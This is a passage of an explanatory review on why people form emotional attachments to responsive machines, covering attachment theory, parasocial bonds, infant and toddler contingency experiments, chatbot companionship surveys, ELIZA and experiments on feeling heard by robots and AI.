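# Emotional attachment to responsive machines and the design of AI assistants

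## What attachment, responsiveness and parasocial relationships are

Emotional attachment to responsive machines means forming lasting emotional ties to devices and programs that react to their users. Today these machines are mostly chatbots, which converse in ordinary language. Some are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, built for continuing personal relationships. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, built for tasks and questions, though some people also use them for company.

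Psychologists study emotional ties to machines using attachment theory and research on parasocial relationships, neither of which fits chatbots exactly. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their parents. Research on parasocial relationships, which are one-sided emotional ties to media figures who do not know the person, began with radio and television audiences.

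### The attachment system

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby (1907–1990) wanted to explain why infants cry, cling and search frantically when separated from their parents. Psychoanalysts of the time saw this behaviour as an immature defence against emotional pain. Bowlby pointed out that many other mammals do the same, and proposed an evolutionary reason. An infant that cannot feed or protect itself survives by staying close to an adult who can, so natural selection favoured a motivational system that keeps it close. Bowlby called this adult the attachment figure.

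The attachment system works as a control loop, which *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, a University of Illinois overview of the field, describes. The child keeps checking whether the attachment figure is nearby, accessible and attentive. When the figure seems to be all three, the child feels secure and plays or explores. Otherwise, the child becomes anxious and tries to restore contact, first by looking around, then by calling out or following. These efforts continue until the child regains enough closeness or wears down during a long separation, a state Bowlby associated with despair. Other kinds of stress also activate the system, as when a toddler playing across the room hears a dog bark and runs to a parent.

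Whether an attachment figure is accessible and attentive depends on how they behave, not just on how near they are. A father absorbed in a football match may seem unavailable to a child on the same sofa. Psychological closeness can also relieve distress, as when a phone call calms someone whose partner is abroad. Attachment theory therefore already allowed for bonds that people maintain largely through words.

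Bowlby thought that attachment lasted from the cradle to the grave, but researchers did not take up the adult half of the idea seriously until the 1980s. In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver argued that romantic love is partly a product of the same system. They noted that lovers, like infants, feel safe when the other is nearby and responsive and insecure when the other is out of reach. (They also noted that both use baby talk.)

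An attachment bond is a lasting tie to a particular figure, and researchers recognise it by four markers. The first is seeking closeness, as when a man messages his wife at lunchtime with little to report. The second is separation distress, the sadness, longing or anxiety that follows when the figure is absent or lost. A student might spend the first week at university homesick for one parent. The third is using the figure as a safe haven, a source of comfort in distress, as when someone leaves a frightening medical appointment and phones a sister before anyone else. The fourth is using the figure as a secure base, a source of confidence to explore and act elsewhere. A child climbs higher with a parent nearby, and an adult may risk a change of career because a partner will be there however it turns out.

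Fondness and heavy use are not enough to meet these markers. A regular at a café may go every morning and grumble when it closes for August, yet never think of turning to it after bad news. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of companion apps show all four markers, but rates the evidence for the secure base as the most tentative.

### Secure and insecure patterns

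People differ in how they run this loop. Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth (1913–1999) devised a laboratory procedure called the strange situation that let her observe these differences. She and her students separated 12-month-old infants from a parent and then reunited them, watching the reunion as closely as the separation. About 60% of infants, whom Ainsworth called secure, became upset when the parent left, sought the parent out when they returned and calmed down easily. Up to 20%, the anxious-resistant infants, were extremely distressed by the separation and hard to soothe afterwards, and seemed to want both to be comforted and to punish the parent. Another 20% or so, the avoidant infants, showed little distress and turned away from the returning parent, sometimes towards the toys.

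Avoidant infants appear calm when separated, but researchers who measured their heart rate and stress hormones found that the separation distressed them too. Outward behaviour therefore does not reliably show whether an absence matters to someone.

Ainsworth also found that, at home, parents of secure infants tended to respond to their children's needs, while parents of insecure infants were often insensitive, inconsistent or rejecting. These are correlations, so they don't show how much the parents caused the patterns. Responsiveness also matters to adults, who rate attentiveness, warmth and sensitivity as the most attractive qualities in a possible long-term partner.

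Hazan and Shaver first sorted adults into the same three types by asking them to pick one of three short self-descriptions, and got roughly the same 60/20/20 split. Later work replaced the types with scales. Kelly Brennan and colleagues (1998) collected many statements about close relationships, looked at which ones people tended to endorse together, and found two underlying dimensions, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. People high in anxiety fear rejection and worry about whether a partner is available, responsive and attentive. People high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and prefer not to rely on others or open up to them. Secure adults are low on both. Researchers who watched couples at an airport found that those about to part showed more attachment behaviour than those travelling together, and that highly avoidant adults showed much less of it.

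A person's place on these dimensions can change over time and differ between relationships. The University of Illinois overview reports correlations of about 0.20 to 0.50 between how secure people feel with a parent and how secure they feel with a romantic partner. The one long-term study it cites, which followed infants for twenty years, found a correlation of only 0.17 between security at age one and security in adult romantic relationships. Knowing that someone is anxious with partners therefore gives only a hint of how they will relate to a chatbot.

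### One-sided bonds with media figures

In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an essay in the journal *Psychiatry* about how radio, television and film audiences come to feel they have met the performers. They named this seeming face-to-face relationship "para-social". The presenters of what they called personality programmes worked hard to create it, and *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’* collects passages that show why Horton and Wohl described the result as an "illusion of intimacy". The relationship was inevitably one-sided, and a performer could only suggest that it was mutual.

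The standard example is the viewer of a nightly news programme who talks back to the screen, misses the anchor during holidays and trusts that anchor's account over a stranger's. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university explainer, notes that such a viewer may grieve when the anchor retires. The feeling is real, but the interaction is limited because, as Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, the performer's actions reach the viewer but no reaction can travel back. A host who says "good to see you again" says it to everyone and cannot tell if a viewer has left the room.

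A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just typed, and most chatbots produce nothing if the user types nothing. A chatbot user therefore takes part in an actual exchange, whereas a television viewer has to imagine one. It remains doubtful whether anyone at the other end of the chatbot exchange knows or cares about the user.

This explains an apparent contradiction in the research. De Freitas lists reciprocity among the features that set AI companions apart from celebrities, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, write that chatbots lack true reciprocity. De Freitas means that the partner can respond to what the individual does, which chatbots can. Zhang and colleagues are contrasting chatbots with human relationships, in which the other person also has a stake. Many researchers still call bonds with chatbots parasocial,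 but the label fits only in the sense that the chatbot has no stake in the relationship.

### Responsiveness, warmth and human-likeness

In everyday use, "responsive" can mean two things. The first is contingency, the degree to which an object's behaviour depends on what the person has just done. The second is perceived responsiveness, a person's sense that a partner understands, values and cares for them, whether or not the partner does. An automatic door is highly contingent, but people don't feel understood by it, so contingency alone is not enough to produce perceived responsiveness.

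A message can be warm without being contingent on what its recipient does. A printed birthday card is warm, but it would read the same whatever its recipient had done that year. A shop-window mannequin is human-like but neither warm nor contingent. A chatbot can combine all of these qualities in one sentence, which makes them easy to confuse.

An example helps to separate them. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test for the second time and dreads telling her father. The chatbot replies, "That sounds disheartening, especially after you worked so hard on roundabouts last week. I felt sad when I read it, and I've missed our talks. You can take another test after ten working days."

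The first sentence consists of attunement cues, which are outputs signalling that the system has registered the user's state and cares about it. "Disheartening" names her feeling, and the roundabouts are a personal detail she mentioned earlier. The second sentence consists of anthropomorphic cues, which present the system as having a human-like inner life. "I felt sad" attributes an emotion to the system, and "I've missed our talks" attributes to it a longing for her between conversations. The last sentence is contingent because it responds to her situation, but it contains neither kind of cue, and a timetable could have provided the same information.

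A designer could delete the second sentence, and the reply would still be attentive to her without claiming any feelings. Deleting the first instead would produce a chatbot that talks about its own sadness while taking little notice of hers. In practice, attunement and claims about an inner life are sometimes hard to tell apart. Mentioning the roundabouts is attunement, whereas "I keep thinking about what you told me" also claims that the chatbot thinks about the conversation while the user is away. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a stock courtesy that some readers will take as a claim to feel sorry and others will hardly notice.

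Experiments often vary these features together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran month-long trials in which they turned a model's "relationship-seeking" behaviour up or down. They define this behaviour as a combination of anthropomorphic cues (expressions of personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience) and relationship-building actions (gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the relationship). A single setting controlled all of these, and the models at its two ends also differed in warmth and formality. A design like this can show that the combination matters, but it can't separate the effect of the humour from that of the apparent interest in the user.

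### How many people use chatbots for company

Before those trials began, Kirk and colleagues asked their 2,028 participants, UK adults chosen to match the census, how they already used AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% used a product designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have used it for these purposes.

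Figures for American adults are similar. In a survey reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or roughly one in eleven of all adults online, considered the bot a friend.

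Surveys of young people produce larger numbers, partly because they count more kinds of use. The most widely quoted is Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The organisation, which studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" available to text or talk with at any time. As Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out, this included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to how many teenagers turn to a chatbot when they are upset. But a third had at some point chosen an AI companion over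 a person for a conversation about something important or serious.

More recently, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world. According to the report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had an AI companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, most of those with an AI companion must have had one. Among younger children, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have tried a chatbot or companion, but that figure covers all uses, including homework.

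The companies' own user counts are also hard to interpret, because not everyone who opens a companion app wants a companion. De Freitas cites more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. On Character.AI, people chat with romantic partners, fictional characters, mentors or therapists that they or other users have written. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. Some of this is role-play, but asking only about people's main purpose will still miss many who have come to describe the chatbot as a friend or partner.

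People who use AI in this way often report feeling understood. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Downes, 2026) quotes the Elon survey's finding that users feel AI understands them, "sometimes better than other people do". This feeling matters in attachment theory because attachment depends at each stage on what the person perceives. Infants become alarmed when a parent seems inattentive, and anxious adults worry about whether a partner is responsive. Between people, perceived and actual attention usually go together, since a parent who never notices the crying will not come. A chatbot can name the feeling, recall the roundabouts and answer within seconds whether or not it understands anything. A bond therefore seems to need only the signs of understanding. It is unclear why those signs still comfort people who would readily say that there may be no understanding behind them.

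## How an object that reacts comes to be treated as a social partner

A tendency that appears before language may be part of the explanation. In their first year, infants begin to treat an unfamiliar object as a social partner if it reacts to what they do, even when it has no face. Adults who watch such an object describe it as looking around or wanting to talk, although they know it is a machine.

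### Measuring contingency

An object can be busy without reacting to anyone. To find out whether it is reacting to a particular person, an observer has to compare what it does when the person acts with what it does when the person doesn't. Researchers who study learning therefore define contingency as a difference between two probabilities, which Moore, Lagnado and colleagues, in *Feelings of control*, write as

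Δp = P(E|A) − P(E|~A)

Here A is an action and E is an effect that may follow it. For a possible social partner, Δp is the probability that it reacts when the person acts, minus the probability that it reacts the same way when the person does not act.

Suppose a baby sits opposite a toy that can beep, and an observer divides 100 seconds into one-second intervals. The baby babbles in 20 intervals, and the toy beeps in 18 of them, a probability of 0.90. It also beeps in 12 of the 80 intervals when the baby is silent, a probability of 0.15. The difference, 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, is the contingency, which measures how much the toy's beeping depends on the baby's babbling. A second toy also beeps 30 times, but independently of the babbling, in 6 of the 20 babbling intervals and 24 of the 80 silent ones. Both probabilities are 0.30, so its contingency is 0.

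People are sensitive to how often an event occurs when they do nothing, as well as how often it follows their actions. Moore and colleagues had participants choose on each trial whether to press a key, then report when they had pressed it. For one group of 19, a tone followed half of the presses throughout the experiment. In some blocks the tone sounded only after a press (a contingency of 0.5), and in others it also sounded on half of the trials without a press (a contingency of 0). When a tone followed a press, participants reported the press as 13 milliseconds closer to the tone in the first kind of block than in the second. The tone was equally likely to follow a press in both, so the difference must have come from what happened when participants did nothing.

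The formula doesn't measure whether a reaction suits the action, so a light switch scores nearly 1. Severino, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms*, use a stricter definition of social contingency that requires responses to be "timely and relevant" as well as reliable. A television presenter fails both tests. A chatbot scores close to 1 on the formula, and its replies are usually relevant too.

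### The furry object

Infants tend to look where another person is looking, which researchers call gaze following. If they do this because they see the person as attending to something, they should also follow the "gaze" of anything else that seems able to attend. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested this with 83 infants aged 12 months in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*

One group faced an adult stranger, who murmured and winked in response to them. The other four groups faced a brown, furry, dog-sized object with a light and a beeper inside. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for two of these groups, and only a hole for the light to shine through for the other two. The researchers also varied whether the object reacted to the infant. In the contingent groups, it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved. Each infant in the non-contingent groups saw the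 same amount and rate of activity as a paired infant in the contingent groups, regardless of their own behaviour. This pairing, called a yoked control, rules out the possibility that infants just prefer a livelier object. The object reacted within a second to 90% of infants' actions in the contingent groups, compared with 14%, by coincidence, in the non-contingent groups.

After a minute of this, the object beeped, turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps and stayed there for about eight seconds. Each infant saw four turns. The researchers counted looks in the direction the object turned and subtracted looks the opposite way, so an infant who ignored the turns would score around zero.

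In *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects* (1997), Johnson showed the same four versions of the object to 53 undergraduates. Adults were unlikely to babble at the object, so a confederate talked to it while the students watched. Johnson then asked the students to describe and explain what they had seen, and counted how many used mental terms, such as saying the object "wanted to talk".

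| What participants faced | Infants' mean score | Infants who looked mostly in the direction of the turn | Adults who used mental terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who reacted | 1.62 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Object with a face that reacted | 1.54 | 10 of 13 | 67% |
| Object without a face that reacted | 1.35 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| Object with a face that did not react | 1.18 | 8 of 13 | 83% |
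| Object with neither | −0.46 | 6 of 19 | 6% |

Infants followed the faceless object if it had reacted to them, but not if it hadn't (−0.46, not reliably different from zero). Reacting was therefore enough to make infants follow an object, but it wasn't necessary, because they also followed an object that had a face and ignored them. They did not follow clearly more when the object both had a face and reacted than when it did only one of these, and they followed the furry object with both about as readily as they followed a human being.

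The object that infants ignored had the same fur, shape and turning motion as the faceless one they followed, so none of these can explain why they followed only one. Infants also looked away from the two objects about equally often, which suggests they were no less alert with the one they ignored. Johnson and colleagues conclude that infants were responding to signs that the object had intentions, but accept that infants might have learned to follow anything that reacts to them without attributing a mind to it.

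The yoked controls did not account for one difference between the groups. Before each session, the infant watched an assistant greet the object, which turned, beeped and flashed in reply in the contingent groups but stayed silent and still in the others. Infants in the contingent groups had therefore also seen what looked like a short conversation between the object and an adult.

In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants* (2011), Deligianni, Senju and colleagues closed this gap by removing people from the procedure. They showed 36 infants a faceless shape in the middle of a computer screen. For half of the infants, the shape moved and made sounds whenever an eye tracker detected that they had looked at it for a fraction of a second. Each of the other 18 watched a recording of what one infant in the first group had seen. After several animations,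 the shape turned towards one of two objects in the lower corners.

Of the infants who had controlled the shape, 15 looked first more often at the object it had turned towards than at the other one, and only one did the reverse. Among those who saw the recording, the split was 10 to 7, close to chance. Both groups spent about half of the session looking at the central shape, so the recording held their attention about as well. The groups were small, and in one version of the analysis the difference in first looks fell just short of statistical significance, but looking times for the objects showed the same pattern. Deligianni and colleagues suggest that a contingent reaction gives an infant "the illusion of being addressed", much as eye contact does.

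Infants can follow someone's gaze without being attached to that person, though. In the 1998 experiment, they followed the gaze of a stranger they had known for a minute. These experiments show how an object comes to count as a possible partner, which requires much less than an attachment bond does.

### Which reactions seem social

Many things that react to what people do never come to seem like social partners. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, give the examples of mirrors and the sound of a piano as someone plays it. In their experiments, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an experimenter interact with a faceless furry object that beeped in reply. When the experimenter talked to the object, or smiled and clapped at it playfully, the infants later looked in the direction it turned. When the experimenter knocked two sticks together with a neutral expression, they did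 not, although the beeps depended just as closely on the experimenter's actions.

Adults showed the same pattern. After watching a conversation, 11 of 19 described the object in mental terms. Only 2 of 17 did after watching the stick-clapping, and the figure was the same when the object "replied" to the flashing lights of another strange object. So the exchange has to look social to an onlooker, whereas for an infant taking part, a shape that moves when looked at seems to be enough. Beier and Carey infer that separate mechanisms handle the two cases. A chatbot user takes part in an exchange that also looks like a conversation, so a chatbot could engage both mechanisms.

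None of these adults believed that the box covered in fake fur was alive. Beier and Carey consider two reasons why the adults might still have said it was looking for something. One is that the mechanism seen in infants stays active in adulthood, whatever the person believes, and makes mental language feel natural for describing the object. The other is that the adults guessed the experimenter was pretending and joined in. But when the experimenter also pretended with an object that never replied, only 6 of 20 adults used mental terms. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, though written answers aren't enough to decide between the two. If the first explanation is right, a person can react socially to a machine while sincerely denying that it has a mind.

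Predictability also matters. In Tauzin and Gergely (2021), *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution...*, 10-month-old infants watched two unfamiliar entities exchange signals. The infants treated the entities as agents when each signal partly depended on the one before, but not when the signals were identical or random. Identical signals may fail because they can't carry new information, and random ones because they have no connection to what came before. In a later theoretical paper, Tauzin argues that timing alone is not enough and that infants also track what a partner does and how.

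This is hard to reconcile with the shape on the screen, which infants treated as a social partner even though it made the same movement and sound every time. Most likely, people need less evidence when the object is reacting to them. A chatbot meets the stricter standard anyway, because it reliably replies, its replies depend on what the user wrote, and they are rarely worded the same way twice.

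### A robot among toddlers

The infant experiments lasted minutes. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) tested whether children's interest in a robot could last for months. Commercial robots of the time seldom held anyone's interest for more than ten hours in total. QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid robot built by Sony, spent 45 sessions averaging 50 minutes each with a nursery class of about 12 toddlers in San Diego over five months.

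In the first ten sessions, the robot QRIO had an impressive range of movements but did not seem responsive. A human operator tried to fix this by telling it to wave at particular children, but the child had gone by the time it waved. From session 11, the researchers had QRIO giggle immediately whenever a child touched its head. They report that this simple reflex made clear to the children that the robot was responding to them, and that the giggle continued to start interactions for the rest of the study. Touches to the head, face, trunk and legs peaked around session 16.

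Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched 15 randomly chosen sessions and rated the quality of interaction by turning a dial. Their ratings rose through the first 27 sessions. For the next 15 sessions, the researchers made the robot, QRIO, highly predictable, at first by having it dance to the same song 20 times in a row. The ratings fell sharply, then recovered in the last three sessions, when QRIO had its full repertoire back.

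The toddlers came to touch QRIO mainly on the hands and arms, as they touched each other. They hugged it more than any other toy in the study, although it was harder to lift than an inanimate robot that looked similar. They never hugged the teddy bear. They treated the inanimate robot roughly, but never QRIO. When QRIO's battery ran low and it lay down, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night".

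Tanaka and colleagues describe this as long-term bonding, which goes further than their evidence. They studied a single class and had no comparison group with an unresponsive robot. Interaction might have improved after session 11 without the giggle, as the children got used to QRIO. The teachers also taught the children to be careful with the robot, which could account for some of the gentleness. They did not test whether toddlers would go to QRIO for comfort when frightened, or miss it after the study ended.

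The cause of the decline is also unclear, because the robot became less varied and much less responsive at the same time. In the six repeated-song sessions, QRIO played the same song 20 times. It performed a fixed dance in half of these sessions and moved in response to motion picked up by its cameras in the other half. Ratings fell just as much with the responsive dance, which suggests that the loss of variety caused the decline.

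A smaller experiment did include a control group. In *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”*, Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 16 children aged two and three to one of two versions of Keepon, a small silicone robot. A hidden operator made one version react to the child, while the other replayed movements from a session with a different child. Total looking time did not differ reliably between the groups, but over nearly seven minutes, children with the replaying robot lost interest while those with the reacting one stayed interested.

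The reacting robot also seemed to make children warier at first. Children who met it tended to stay near their mothers for the first 100 seconds, while the other children moved around more freely. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that lifelike reactions from something so unlike a person unsettled the children. In attachment terms, the mother was the secure base from which they could explore the robot and other things.

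### From partner to attachment figure

An attachment bond can form without contingency. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow showed that infant monkeys can become attached to an object that never responds to them. He separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, a bare wire frame and a figure covered in soft cloth. The monkeys spent most of the day clinging to the cloth figure, even when only the wire one provided milk, and they ran to it when something frightened them. Harlow, whom Tanaka and colleagues quote, called the comfort of contact "a variable of overwhelming importance" in the development of affection.

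The monkeys sought closeness to the cloth mother and used it as a safe haven, two markers of an attachment bond. So, at least in monkeys, some parts of a bond can form with an object that doesn't respond. But the cloth mother was a poor substitute in the long run, and monkeys raised without real companions grew up socially disturbed. Unlike the cloth mother, a chatbot responds to nearly everything but provides no physical contact.

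Infants evidently expect people to respond to them, and they mind when the responses stop. In the still-face experiment, which the American psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in the 1970s, a mother plays with her baby as usual, then keeps her face still and stops responding for a couple of minutes. Babies typically try to win her back by smiling and reaching, and then turn away or become upset.

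The procedure does not isolate contingency, however, because the mother's expressions and voice disappear along with her responses. Yamamoto and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which mother and baby interact over a video link and the baby later sees a recording of the mother's half of the exchange. In the recording, she smiles and talks as before, but no longer in reply to the baby. Infants can tell the recording from the live exchange. Even so, a baby's protest when replies stop does not show that replies created the bond.

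The largest body of evidence concerns caregiver sensitivity, which means noticing a child's signals, interpreting them correctly and responding quickly and appropriately. In the newest synthesis, published in *Annual Research Review*, Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026) combined 253 studies with 37,444 participants and found a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and attachment security. That is moderate by the standards of psychology, with differences in sensitivity accounting for about 6% of the differences in security.

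These studies measure whether an existing bond is secure. *The Relation Between Attachment and Depression in Children and Adolescents* explains that insecurely attached children have also formed a bond, even with a caregiver who rejects them or responds inconsistently.

Very deprived children may be an exception. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review, includes a study of children in institutions in Bucharest. Researchers could not classify the attachment of 12.6% of these children because they showed too little attachment behaviour, even towards their favourite caregiver. A bond may therefore need some minimum of responsive care, but these children had also lacked much else.

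It is also hard to say how much of the 0.25 is due to contingency, because a sensitive parent responds fittingly as well as promptly, and usually with affection. According to *A systematic review of observational and report‐based measures of caregiver sensitivity*, many of the instruments treat warmth as central to sensitivity, so they can miss parents who respond well but show it through closeness and routine care. Raby (2026), in *Synthesizing five decades of research on sensitive caregiving*, notes that parental warmth is linked to children's development about as strongly as sensitivity is. Randomised trials, which Raby considers a better test of causes, show that parenting programmes improve attachment security, but these programmes can change several aspects of parenting at once.

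The evidence that contingency matters is therefore strongest for the start of a relationship. Within a minute or two, contingent reactions can lead an infant to follow an unfamiliar object and an adult to credit it with wishes. They may also help to hold a child's interest for longer, provided that they vary. Contingency explains much less well why a particular partner becomes a source of comfort or why its absence hurts.

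Contingency also can't explain why some chatbot users become attached and others don't. Chatbots reply to everyone who types to them, whether the person wants a spreadsheet formula or sympathy after a funeral, so contingency is nearly the same for all users. The differences in attachment must come from what the replies contain and what users bring to them, including whether a reply leaves the user feeling understood.

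## How people come to feel understood by a machine

Closeness between people usually grows through repeated exchanges in which one person reveals something personal and the other responds. In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described the steps of this exchange in what is now called the intimacy process model. Their model was about people, but it also explains how someone could feel understood by a machine even if the machine understands nothing.

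### The intimacy process model

The exchange starts when one person discloses something about themselves, such as a worry. The partner responds, and the discloser interprets the response. If it makes them feel understood, cared for and validated (that is, that their feelings are treated as reasonable), they feel closer to the partner. They then tend to disclose more, often something more private, which starts the next round. If they read the response as cold or careless, they tend to change the subject.

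Suppose the woman who failed her driving test texts a friend who knows exactly how she feels but is busy at work and replies, "Oh no, talk later." She may take this for indifference and not mention her father. The chatbot's remark about last week's roundabouts may lead her to describe the last time she disappointed him. What she says next depends on how she reads each reply, even though the friend understands her and the chatbot perhaps does not.

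A partner's actual understanding affects a conversation only by shaping the partner's responses. A language model can produce fitting responses because it has learned from an enormous number of human conversations.

The discloser's beliefs about the partner still matter, because people interpret a response through what they expect, want and fear. Reis and Shaver called this the interpretive filter. "We're sorry for your loss" means more from a neighbour than from a bank's automated letter. Knowing that a reply came from a program may likewise change how someone reads it, and experiments can measure the size of that effect.

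Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) infer from the model in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people should feel connected to a chatbot if they regularly tell it personal things and perceive its replies as understanding, validating and caring. Their review finds that at least some users meet both conditions. In one experiment, participants told a secret to either a chatbot or a person, and coders judged the disclosures equally intimate. Some Replika users said in interviews that they had shared secrets with the app that they had never told anyone else.

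In *Beyond Human Bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users and also found that disclosure deepened the relationship, although the users did not expect the chatbot to benefit from it. *Illusions of Intimacy*, an analysis of more than 30,000 conversations that users had shared online, found that companion chatbots consistently mirror users' emotions and affirm what they say. People who give interviews or post their chats are probably more attached than most users, so these studies show that the loop can occur with a chatbot but not how often it does.

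### ELIZA

The first chatbot, ELIZA, made people feel understood using simple rules for processing text. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a person-centred psychotherapist, who mostly reflects clients' own words back to them. The program searched each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one, replaced "I" with "you" and "my" with "your", and put the pieces into a template. A user who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked how long they had been unhappy. When ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

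Smith and colleagues report that people who used ELIZA said they felt it truly understood them, and even asked for time alone with it. It helped that ELIZA played a therapist, because a therapist who answers a remark about boats with "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking. Users could therefore assume an understanding that the program lacked.

ELIZA's replies were contingent on what the user said, since they reused the user's words, but they contained few signs of care. The evidence about its users is also anecdotal, with no comparison group. To find out how signs of understanding and care affect people, researchers have to show them to some people and withhold them from others.

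### A robot that nods

Birnbaum, Mizrahi, Reis and colleagues (2016), in *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, ran such an experiment with a desk robot called Travis. Travis is 28 centimetres tall and looks vaguely like a creature, but has no face. It can nod and sway, and it "spoke" by showing sentences on a tablet, one at a time, for five seconds each.

In the first study, 102 students at an Israeli university each told Travis about a current problem, such as an argument or money trouble. The researchers said they were testing a new speech-comprehension algorithm. Students described the circumstances, then their thoughts and feelings, then anything else that mattered. For half the students, Travis faced them, swayed gently, nodded as they talked and answered each part with a stock phrase such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". For the other half, it stayed still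 and only asked them to continue.

Afterwards the students rated nine statements about the robot's responsiveness, such as "The robot really listened to me". They also rated its other qualities and how much they would want its company when alone or during something stressful, such as dental treatment. Two judges who did not know the hypotheses watched the videos and rated each student's disclosure and approach behaviour, which included leaning towards the robot, smiling and keeping eye contact.

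The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure (scale) | Responsive robot | Unresponsive robot | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived responsiveness (1–5) | 3.23 | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| Sociability (1–7) | 4.45 | 3.10 | 1.30 |
| Competence (1–7) | 4.18 | 3.28 | 1.00 |
| Approach behaviour (1–5) | 3.14 | 2.62 | 0.86 |
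| Wish for its company (1–5) | 2.20 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Disclosure (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.60 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Attractiveness (1–7) | 2.98 | 2.81 | 0.17 (not significant) |

A few nods and stock phrases had a very large effect on whether students felt the robot had listened to them. The effects were smaller on students' wish to rely on the robot than on their impressions of it. Even with the responsive robot, their wish for its company at the dentist averaged only 2.20 on a scale where 1 means "not at all". Birnbaum and colleagues conclude that people can treat such a robot as a safe haven, but this low average is weak evidence for that.

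The null result for disclosure matters because the intimacy process model predicts that people who feel understood will then reveal more. Students had little chance to do so in this experiment, because the instructions told everyone to describe a personal problem and suggested what to cover in each part. Both groups disclosed a good deal.

The second study tested whether the robot could serve as something like a secure base, making people more confident in a stressful task after they talked to it. Seventy-four single students told Travis about a recent dating experience that had made them feel attractive. Travis either responded with phrases such as "Wow, that's really great!" or barely reacted. Each student then had two minutes to introduce themselves on video to potential partners, and rated how attractive they would seem to someone watching.

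Students who had talked to the responsive robot rated themselves at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.06 for the others (d = 0.59). In a mediation analysis, perceived responsiveness accounted for about 0.33 points of this 0.44-point difference, and the remaining 0.11 was not reliably different from zero. This fits the model, in which the robot's behaviour affects people only through how they perceive it.

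The result has other possible explanations. The researchers randomly assigned the robot's behaviour but not how the students perceived it, so a better mood could have raised both ratings. Travis had also just reacted with delight to a story about being desirable, which students may have taken as a compliment. And without a group that met no robot, it is unclear whether the responsive robot raised students' confidence or the silent one, whose behaviour the researchers compare to giving someone "the cold shoulder", lowered it.

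Both studies have further limitations. The students believed that a machine was responding, but the understanding came from a hidden person in another room, who listened to each student, chose the phrases, sometimes adjusted them to fit the story, and timed the nods. Each student also met Travis only once, for up to seven minutes.

### What happens when people know that a reply is from AI

Language models have removed the need for a hidden operator. They also let researchers separate who wrote a reply from who the recipient thinks wrote it, which are usually the same.

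In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with both kinds of reply similar in length. The researchers told some recipients of each kind of reply who had really written it and misled the others. The participants, about 455 in all, felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

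In USC Marshall's account of the research, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says that the benefit of AI-written replies and the harm from labeling them as AI essentially cancel each other out. When replies were labeled honestly, people therefore felt about equally heard by the AI and by a stranger. The AI's advantage seems to come partly from holding back advice. It gave emotional support, while the human writers more often offered practical suggestions.

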